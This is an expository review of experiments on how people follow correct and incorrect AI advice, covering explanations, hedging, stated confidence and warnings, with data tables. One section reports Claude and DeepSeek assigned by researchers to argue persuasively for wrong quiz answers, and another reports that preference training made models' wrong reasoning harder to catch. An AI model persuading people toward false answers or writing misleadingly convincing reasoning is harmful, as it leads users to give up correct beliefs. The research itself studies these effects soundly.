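The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot talked people out of a right answer. People without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of those who followed its wrong answers would have made the same mistake on their own. Nobody recorded an answer before consulting it, so reversals can't be counted directly, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points over all puzzles compared with having no chatbot. If that drop came entirely from puzzles where people opened the chat, it amounts to about 27 right answers lost per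 100 consultations.

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it still solved more of the puzzles (about 51%) than people without it. By the break-even calculation used for the medical experiments, it needed to be right only about 36% of the time to help. It also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%.

Time pressure, which leaves less room for effort, did not make people follow wrong advice more often. In the second experiment, participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 75% for those without a limit. The limit did lower accuracy from 47% to 33% on a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, and participants with the limit who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer usually failed to find the right one.

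Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' view that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Seven trick questions can't establish that, because they are well suited to catching people who don't stop to think, and most everyday questions don't have a tempting wrong answer that a moment's thought would expose.

### When the alternative is "I don't know"

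Without AI, people often have no answer to harder questions, so they have no correct belief to be talked out of. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

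In one of the experiments, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. Across the groups not paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The effects were just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, so they can't come only from unsure people choosing to ask for it.

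The third of the numbered studies shows where the additional wrong answers came from. The last column below is whatever remains after right answers and "I don't know":

| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Participants gave no answers before seeing the advice but, as in the experiment with fund providers, comparing randomly assigned groups gives a minimum for how many right answers were lost. In the unpaid groups, at least 17 of every 100 answers were wrong or missing but would have been right without the AI. That is more than half of the right answers these people would have given. The share of "I don't know" answers also fell by 30 points, so most of the additional wrong answers came from people who would otherwise have said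 they didn't know.

Some of the 17 were hardly beliefs. The researchers accepted green, brown or blue as the colour of a turtle, so a guess could easily be right. They also accepted "a car" for a question about which vehicle a character drives. The specific answer was a Toyota, and the AI suggested a Fiat 500. A person who would have typed "a car" without help could go from right to wrong by copying the AI's more specific answer.

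### Money at stake

The students in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues earned nothing extra for being right, so they may have had little reason to argue. Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of money by paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer and taking away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for answering "I don't know".

In the study shown above, paid participants asked for advice 4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 times for unpaid participants. With AI available, they answered 16% of questions correctly, compared with 11% for unpaid participants. Without AI, payment made no difference to accuracy. Payment thus reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the AI from 17 percentage points to 11. When the advice appeared automatically, the loss fell from 20 points to 13, but in an earlier study it barely changed, from 18 points to 16.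 Small payments seem to prevent up to about a third of the loss.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants, for each puzzle they solved, 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether they had been right.

| Third experiment | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting | 20% | 42% |
| Followed right advice after consulting | 88% | 92% |
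| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Solved a puzzle when the chatbot was right | 69% | 81% |
| Solved a puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |

Participants became better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected twice as much wrong advice and followed slightly more of the right advice. A general loss of trust would have made them follow less of the right advice too.

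The bottom three rows give no sign that payment and feedback reduced the damage from wrong advice. Motivated people were much more likely to solve a puzzle without help, so they had more right answers to lose. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the other group, and right advice raised it by 17 points, compared with 26. The chatbot would have had to be right about 53% of the time to help them, compared with 31% for the others. These figures are rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot. Motivated people made fewer errors mainly because they did better on the puzzles in general.

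The design can't separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback. The other experiments suggest that each can work alone, and that feedback makes the larger difference when an adviser is consistently bad.

### Surrender or sensible trust

A simpler explanation for much of this behaviour is that people may follow a chatbot because chatbots are usually right. Suppose a participant in Shaw and Nave's first experiment expected the chatbot to solve 90% of the puzzles and knew that people solve about 46%. By the formula for disagreements on two-option questions, the chatbot would be right about 91% of the time when the two disagreed. It would then be sensible to follow nearly all of its advice and to feel more confident afterwards. The participants could not have known that the researchers had told it to give wrong answers.

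Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", but their measure can't separate the two explanations. They counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer, which happened in 73% of the cases where the chatbot was consulted and was wrong. This includes people who checked the chatbot's explanation carefully and were fooled by it, and leaves out people who copied a right answer without reading it.

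Trusting the AI could still have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they ruled this out by choosing questions it would get wrong. Whether trust was sensible depends on what the participants could have known. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these models were often right on all but the hardest, so anyone used to such systems could reasonably expect a good answer. The payment rule also favoured answering, since an answer pays on average whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

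The effect of money is better evidence for surrender. Participants learned nothing new about the AI's accuracy from being paid, yet in two experiments payment raised their own accuracy only when the AI was available. Some unpaid participants must therefore have accepted answers they could have improved with a little more thought. Most of the loss in accuracy remained even with payment, though, and sensible trust can explain that as well as surrender can. Neither idea explains why the students followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. They were thinking about the question, since they were discussing it, and they had no reason to trust the adviser.

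### People who ignore good advice

In other experiments, including those in *Beyond AI advice*, people were stubborn. Zhang's students gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.37, only slightly more than the 0.3 or so found in earlier research on advice, even though they received feedback after every question and could win prizes for accuracy. A weight of 0.61 would have given them the best scores. After seeing the advice, they sometimes gave the AI's answer a 10% or lower chance of being right, and in those cases it was right 42% of the time.

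Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. In most of the experiments that find stubbornness, people commit to an answer and then see fixed advice that can't respond to their objections. The bare hints in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues were advice of this kind, and most students ignored them, including most of those who needed correcting. In the other two sets of experiments, the participants who readily followed AI had not first committed to an answer. Many had no firm view, and on the film questions they often had no answer.

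Zhang's average doesn't show that the students tended either to ignore the advice or to move too far towards it. Zhang scored them with a four-option version of the Brier score, on which lower is better and spreading confidence evenly gives 0.75. They scored 0.673. If they had applied their own average weight to every piece of advice and scaled down the other options in proportion, they would have scored 0.588. Raising that weight to the ideal 0.61 would have lowered the score only a little further, to 0.556. Most of the gap between 0.673 and 0.556 came from using the advice unevenly, and the rest from trusting it too little.

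## Explanations and arguments for wrong answers

An AI's answer alone gives people little basis for deciding whether to accept it, and an explanation could give them something to check. If a chatbot says that New York is further north than Rome because it gets more snow, a reader might notice that snow depends on more than latitude and keep their correct belief that Rome is further north. Another reader might find the point about snow convincing and give up that belief, even though they would have kept it if the chatbot had given no explanation.

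An explanation improves discrimination if it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

### When checking is easier than solving

An explanation is most useful when it makes checking an answer much easier than finding it. For example, it is hard to find two numbers that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 and 97 do. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the effort. On this view, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

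They tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits, one of them correct. An AI that was right 80% of the time named an exit, and some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting did not measurably change how often people accepted wrong exits in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve, people with highlighting accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Writing the path out as directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than showing the exit alone, presumably because the directions took a lot of work to follow. When the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.

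In another experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when each solved maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

Explanations work unusually well for mazes because a path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right. Few everyday explanations prove their answers. For example, New York does get more snow than Rome, so a reader could confirm that claim and still choose the wrong city.

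### More agreement, right or wrong

Before the maze experiments, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had identified a problem with studies in which explanations seemed to help. The AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test.

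On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no measurable gain on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help.

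Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared written reasons with highlighting among 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example by crediting effort instead of just saying "good job". Everyone made 20 judgments in each of five conditions, and GPT-4's verdict was right on 16 of each 20. The table shows how often people judged wrongly:

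| | Tutors, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 25% | 54% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 21% | 76% | 13% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 20% | 79% | 10% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 16% | 80% | 12% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasons | 72% | 16% | 84% | 8% |

Written reasons made tutors agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, while highlighting had no measurable effect in either case. Tutors who saw only the verdict agreed with 79% of right verdicts and 66% of wrong ones. With written reasons, the figures were 84% and 75%, so the gap shrank from 13 points to 9. Neither format measurably changed overall accuracy, and written reasons added four or five seconds to a judgment that otherwise took about six.

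Participants who saw the AI's verdict did not answer beforehand, so the baseline is the condition without AI. Wrong verdicts with written reasons raised the error rate by about 23 percentage points among tutors and 26 among lay people. By the break-even calculation used for the medical experiments, adding reasons to a verdict given alone would help tutors on balance if the AI were right more than about 64% of the time, and lay people if it were right more than about 69%.

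### Right answers given up for text and charts

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recorded people's first answers, so their data show how often people who saw explanations switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using details such as grades and debt. After each prediction they saw the AI's, which was right in 11 of 15 cases, and could change their own. One group of 72 saw no explanation. The others saw how much each detail had counted toward the AI's prediction, shown as highlighting (74 people), a bar chart (63) or text (74).

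| | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | RSR + RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 34% | 48% | 1.14 |
| Text, no experience with AI | 73.3% | 76.7% | 1.03 |
| Text, some experience with AI | 36.9% | 51.1% | 1.14 |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 59.0% | 53.0% | 0.94 |

People without AI experience who saw text accepted about three-quarters of the AI predictions that contradicted their own answers, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Experienced users who saw bar charts gave up right answers slightly more often than they corrected wrong ones.

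The subgroup rates are exploratory, and the researchers give no margins of error for them. The whole text group saw at most 296 wrong predictions, and the 73.3% covers only those that contradicted a right answer from someone without AI experience. In the researchers' model of switching in general, text multiplied the odds of a switch by 6.5 compared with no explanation, but the 95% confidence interval is 2.0 to 21.7. Bar charts multiplied the odds by 4.9, with an interval of 1.2 to 20.7.

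The comparison between formats has another weakness. The text and bar chart groups took part in a later round and saw predictions from a newly built AI, while the other groups had seen predictions that the researchers set by hand. Some of the apparent effect of format could come from the predictions being wrong about different students.

Many participants barely read the explanations. In the later round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of them, and 87% of people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI agreed with their first answer in that case, though, and people generally spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed. People who don't read an explanation can't use it to spot an error, but its presence may still make the AI seem well informed.

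### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Specialists may read explanations in their own field more closely. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

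| | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (95% interval) | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation accompanying the diagnosis was right. For the list, the table counts only the first diagnosis.

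Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning rejected wrong advice more often than those who saw the list, but only as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's errors therefore holds only in comparison with the list. The reasoning group also followed right diagnoses about equally often whether the reasoning was sound (91%) or flawed (94%). If they were relying on the reasoning to judge the diagnosis, one would expect them to follow right diagnoses more often when the reasoning was sound.

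Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point difference between those groups. Reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the AI was correct. It had no significant effect on cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every format, but radiologists with AI got about 90% or more of these cases right, so the AI had probably been right on most of them.

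The list's poor result is easier to interpret. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one appeared further down, yet radiologists usually chose the first. The researchers suggest that seeing a list of options discourages doctors from thinking of others. The radiologists didn't give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some may have made the same mistake as the AI independently.

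### Logic, pictures and exam problems

A written explanation is easier to check against a written question than against a picture. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing part of a pattern. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, either a text or a heatmap, accuracy was 49%, but their confidence rose from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

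The result was very different for verbal logic. Eighty people, in groups of 20, answered ten questions from the law school admission test with help from GPT-5, which got six right.

| | AI right: person right | AI wrong: person right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

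GPT-5's explanations helped people both when the model was right and when it was wrong, and raised their accuracy above the model's own 60%. This is the best evidence here that an ordinary written explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong. But the groups were small, and the paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one set may be a copying mistake.

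The expert-written explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had found no benefit from them. One member of that team wrote a logical-sounding argument for every wrong option, in the same concise style as the explanations of right ones. Those arguments may have had fewer flaws for readers to find than GPT-5's explanations of its own wrong answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who mostly could not solve the problems themselves. They split 125 people into five groups of 25 and showed them eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI answered half of the problems correctly, and participants had to say which.

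| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The researchers conclude that only seeing arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was just as wide for those who saw the full reasoning, and both groups were 60.4% accurate overall. Compared with full reasoning, the two-sided arguments made people more cautious about all answers. That is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, but a drawback if the AI is usually right, as it was with two-sided fact-checks. Each percentage rests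 on about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points between any two could be due to chance.

People's ratings of how helpful an explanation was were a poor guide to whether it had helped them. When participants rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the AI's answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

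### Persuaders paid to win

In a conversation, an adviser can keep producing new arguments until the other person gives in. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with people who earned money by persuading others. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for right answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

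| | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

The margin of error is about 4 points for the gains and 5 for the losses. As in the experiment with fund providers, assignment was random, so Claude's false arguments caused people to lose at least 15 right answers in every 100.

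People were still better at resisting false arguments than true ones. Working alone, they got 70% right and 30% wrong, so false arguments could change more than twice as many answers as true ones could. If people had been persuaded equally often in both cases, Claude's false arguments would have lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as its true ones raised it. By the break-even calculation, Claude would do more good than harm if it argued for the right answer more than 55% of the time. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, true arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points and false ones lowered it by 17.5, which raises the threshold to 68%.

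The share of people who accepted Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each quiz question, while its true arguments stayed about as persuasive. People who remained at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it were less willing to follow Claude afterwards. The students whom Jones and colleagues tested without feedback did not become more sceptical. One possible reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues had warned the quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful.

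Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, and the human persuaders wrote 14. Claude also used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than they did. This was the only one of five language features that consistently helped explain Claude's advantage. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive than Claude, so confident wording is at most part of the explanation.

### Which explanations help people catch errors

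Explanations most improved people's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice when people could check them against something in front of them, such as the walls of a maze or the wording of a logic question. Written reasons for judgments about praise, and text or charts showing what an AI had taken into account, mainly made people more likely to agree with the advice. The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is mixed.

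More capable models will not necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones when shown a model's reasoning. They mostly used other AI systems as readers, after comparing them with 19 students. The students correctly judged 84% of answers to maths problems without the reasoning and 81% with it.

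The most accurate models tended to score among the worst on this measure. Training a model on which answers people prefer also seemed to make its mistakes harder to spot. For one model, Zhu and colleagues examined wrong answers to school maths problems that had fooled AI readers who saw no reasoning. When the readers saw the model's reasoning, they caught 72% of these wrong answers before the preference training and 60% after it. AI readers may not be fooled in the same way as people, although *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations also made AI judges accept more answers, both right and wrong.

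Rewording the reasoning did not help readers catch errors. Readers did better when the researchers added information missing from the original reasoning, either by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same problem or by checking its claims against an outside source.

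## Models that say how sure they are or decline to answer

A chatbot that wrongly says New York is further north than Rome might add "but I'm not certain". Those words protect someone who started with the correct answer only if four conditions hold. The model must have a signal that is weaker when its answer is wrong, and its wording must reflect that signal. The person must then read the wording as doubt, and keep the original answer because of it. A stated percentage, such as "60% sure", depends on the same four conditions. A model that declines to answer gives the person no advice to misread or accept, but it still needs a signal that tracks its errors.

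### What a well-placed hedge could do

In the earlier 1,000-question example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%. Suppose that a hedge (a phrase that expresses doubt) lowers the person's switching rate from 50% to 30%, whether the advice is right or wrong.

| Where the AI hedges | Harmful reversals | Helpful reversals | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 35 | 135 | 800 |
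| Every answer | 21 | 81 | 760 |
| 80% of wrong answers, 10% of right ones | 24 | 130 | 806 |

Hedging every answer prevents 14 harmful reversals but also 54 helpful ones, so the person ends with 40 fewer correct answers. Hedging mainly the wrong answers prevents 11 harmful reversals and only 5 helpful ones.

This person gains a net of only six right answers because they still treat hedged and unhedged advice too much alike. With hedges placed this way, the AI is right in 33% of the disagreements where it hedges and in 95% of those where it doesn't. Someone who kept their own answer after every hedge and switched in every other disagreement would end with 929 right answers, more than the AI's 900. Most of that improvement would come from accepting unhedged corrections.

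### From probabilities to words

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can check how probable it considered its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). For trivia questions, they asked a version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

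These probabilities helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not reliably. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the right one had the higher probability 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The search tool that highlighted doubtful measurements in red used a similar signal.

The models' ordinary wording gave people little indication of whether an answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues showed people each question with the model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Given a right answer and a wrong one, people rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time. They also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

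The researchers suggest two causes. Developers train models on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, which may sound too convincing. Once a model has written an answer, it may also produce whatever text best fits that answer.

When a model is told to hedge, its hedges may not mean what they seem to. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, took from earlier research people's readings of 115 expressions of certainty or doubt. They then had GPT-4o use such expressions while answering science questions, and estimated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the model's answers were right.

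| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Best fit to GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 92% | 100% |
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

By these estimates, an answer that GPT-4o introduced with "I think" deserved more trust than one it called "very likely". But the individual numbers are shaky. The same method gave "likely" a value of 0%, which is hard to take literally, and gave exactly the same value to "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume". Some phrases were probably too rare for a reliable estimate. Still, a broader result also suggests that GPT-4o's hedges can mislead. On school maths problems, interpreting them as people normally would predicted its errors worse than chance.

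Several groups have tried to fix this by training models to match their wording to their confidence. Duan and colleagues cite such work from 2024 and 2025 but report that models still sound decisive when their internal probabilities are low. Their method leaves the model unchanged and translates its phrases into fitted probabilities. After a further statistical correction, those probabilities differed from GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of under three percentage points on three tests.

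That is excellent calibration, but it doesn't mean the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones well. An AI that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to reject. In the paper's comparison with other quick methods, the fitted probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one between 57% and 72% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. People given such probabilities would still need to rely on their own knowledge.

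### How people read a hedge

People respond to clear differences in how confident an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on answers introduced by different phrases. They relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The rate was 68% after the neutral "I would answer it's", so people mostly trusted an answer that came with no sign of confidence. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, too few to rank similar phrases.

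In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers rose with each step. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and trusted replies that gave only the answer and how sure the model was least of all. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A long reply can therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at its start. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

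The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal probability by keeping only the judgments in which a participant had happened to see the matching version. In that subset, people's confidence was much closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Yet participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. People can recognise that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. Those who already hold a correct answer can keep it if they doubt the model's, but Steyvers and colleagues did not record what participants thought before seeing the model's answer.

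Explaining why an AI is unsure may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people were more confident in their decisions, by around a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

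In the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, an "unsure" verdict on a false headline made people believe the headline more. People also may not see a hedge as evidence about the answer. Some participants in the medical search experiment described next thought the AI hedged to seem more human or to avoid blame.

### "I'm not sure, but…" in a medical search

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges change people's final answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from what they were told was an AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

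One group saw the answers without hedges. A second group saw half of the answers with first-person openings such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and a third saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
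|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges roughly halved the harm from wrong answers, with no measurable loss when the AI was right. By the break-even calculation used for the medical experiments, the AI without hedges would have to be right about 75% of the time to do more good than harm, compared with about 58% with first-person hedges. The overall improvement from impersonal hedges could be due to chance.

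In the worked example, hedges that were unrelated to accuracy reduced both helpful and harmful reversals. The result here was probably better because participants could look things up. Without AI, 93% of people's answers drew on their own web searches, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI without hedges. In the first-person group, the share was 34% after a hedged answer and 23% after an unhedged one. A hedge that prompts someone to check can improve accuracy even if it appears at random, because checking tends to overturn wrong answers and confirm right ones.

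First-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group was right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect, and they increased rejection of right answers almost as much as of wrong ones. With an impersonal hedge, people's accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and rose from 33% to 48% when it was wrong. These comparisons are exploratory and involve few questions, so the difference between the two kinds of hedge is uncertain.

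The experiment measured overreliance rather than harmful reversals, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most laypeople could not answer and did not record initial judgments. People without AI did best on the questions the AI got wrong, since they found the answers themselves, and the AI mostly kept the others from finding the correct answer. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which could push users towards a rival that hedges less.

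### Overconfident and underconfident AI

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, recorded 252 participants' initial judgments of whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants then saw an AI's answer to each photo, with its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI identified 70% of the photos correctly in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

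Most people did not notice when the percentages were wrong. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told people beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate about itself, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. About three-quarters then described it correctly.

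The paper reports that "misuse" of the AI rose from 28% with accurate percentages to 41% with inflated ones. It defines misuse as the share of tasks in which people switched to a wrong AI answer, but the AI was wrong on only 30% of tasks, so a figure of 41% must use a different denominator. The counts of reversals below are rough estimates based on the reported gains in accuracy and the share of correct advice that people switched to. They assume that people rarely changed their answers except to follow the AI.

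| AI's average stated confidence | Harmful reversals per 100 judgments | Helpful reversals per 100 judgments | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, people not told | 5.2 | 11.7 | 6.5 points |
| 70%, people not told | 7.0 | 18.9 | 11.9 points |
| 80%, people not told | 11.5 | 18.7 | 7.2 points |
| 60%, people told | 6.8 | 13.8 | 7.0 points |
| 70%, people told | 6.6 | 19.1 | 12.5 points |
| 80%, people told | 5.7 | 13.7 | 8.0 points |

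Inflated confidence increased harmful reversals without increasing helpful ones. Understated confidence prevented a few harmful reversals but many more helpful ones, so it reduced accuracy about as much as overconfidence did. This is a good reason not to make a model hedge more than its error rate justifies.

Telling people that the AI was overconfident halved the harmful reversals, but it also prevented about a quarter of the helpful ones, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. People also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. A sensible response would have been to subtract ten points from each of the AI's confidence percentages. People received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

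### Warnings about the whole system

A general warning, like a hedge on every answer, gives people a reason to doubt the system but doesn't help them decide when to doubt it. Blanchard and colleagues' review found that such warnings had weak and mixed effects. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, got better results in three experiments in which people classified images of tissue from fictitious patients. An AI with a consistent bias helped with the first 60 images. It wrongly called some healthy patients ill or, for other participants, some ill patients healthy. Participants then classified 25 more images alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

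In the first experiment, 64 people learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 learned that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 learned nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages describe the same accuracy, but stressing the errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and adopting the bias. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and biases in AI also reduced how much of the bias people adopted.

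The third experiment added a group that received the warning but worked without AI. People with AI help made more errors than this group, even if they had received the warning. The warning therefore removed only part of the harm. Whether the AI's errors were false alarms or missed cases made no significant difference.

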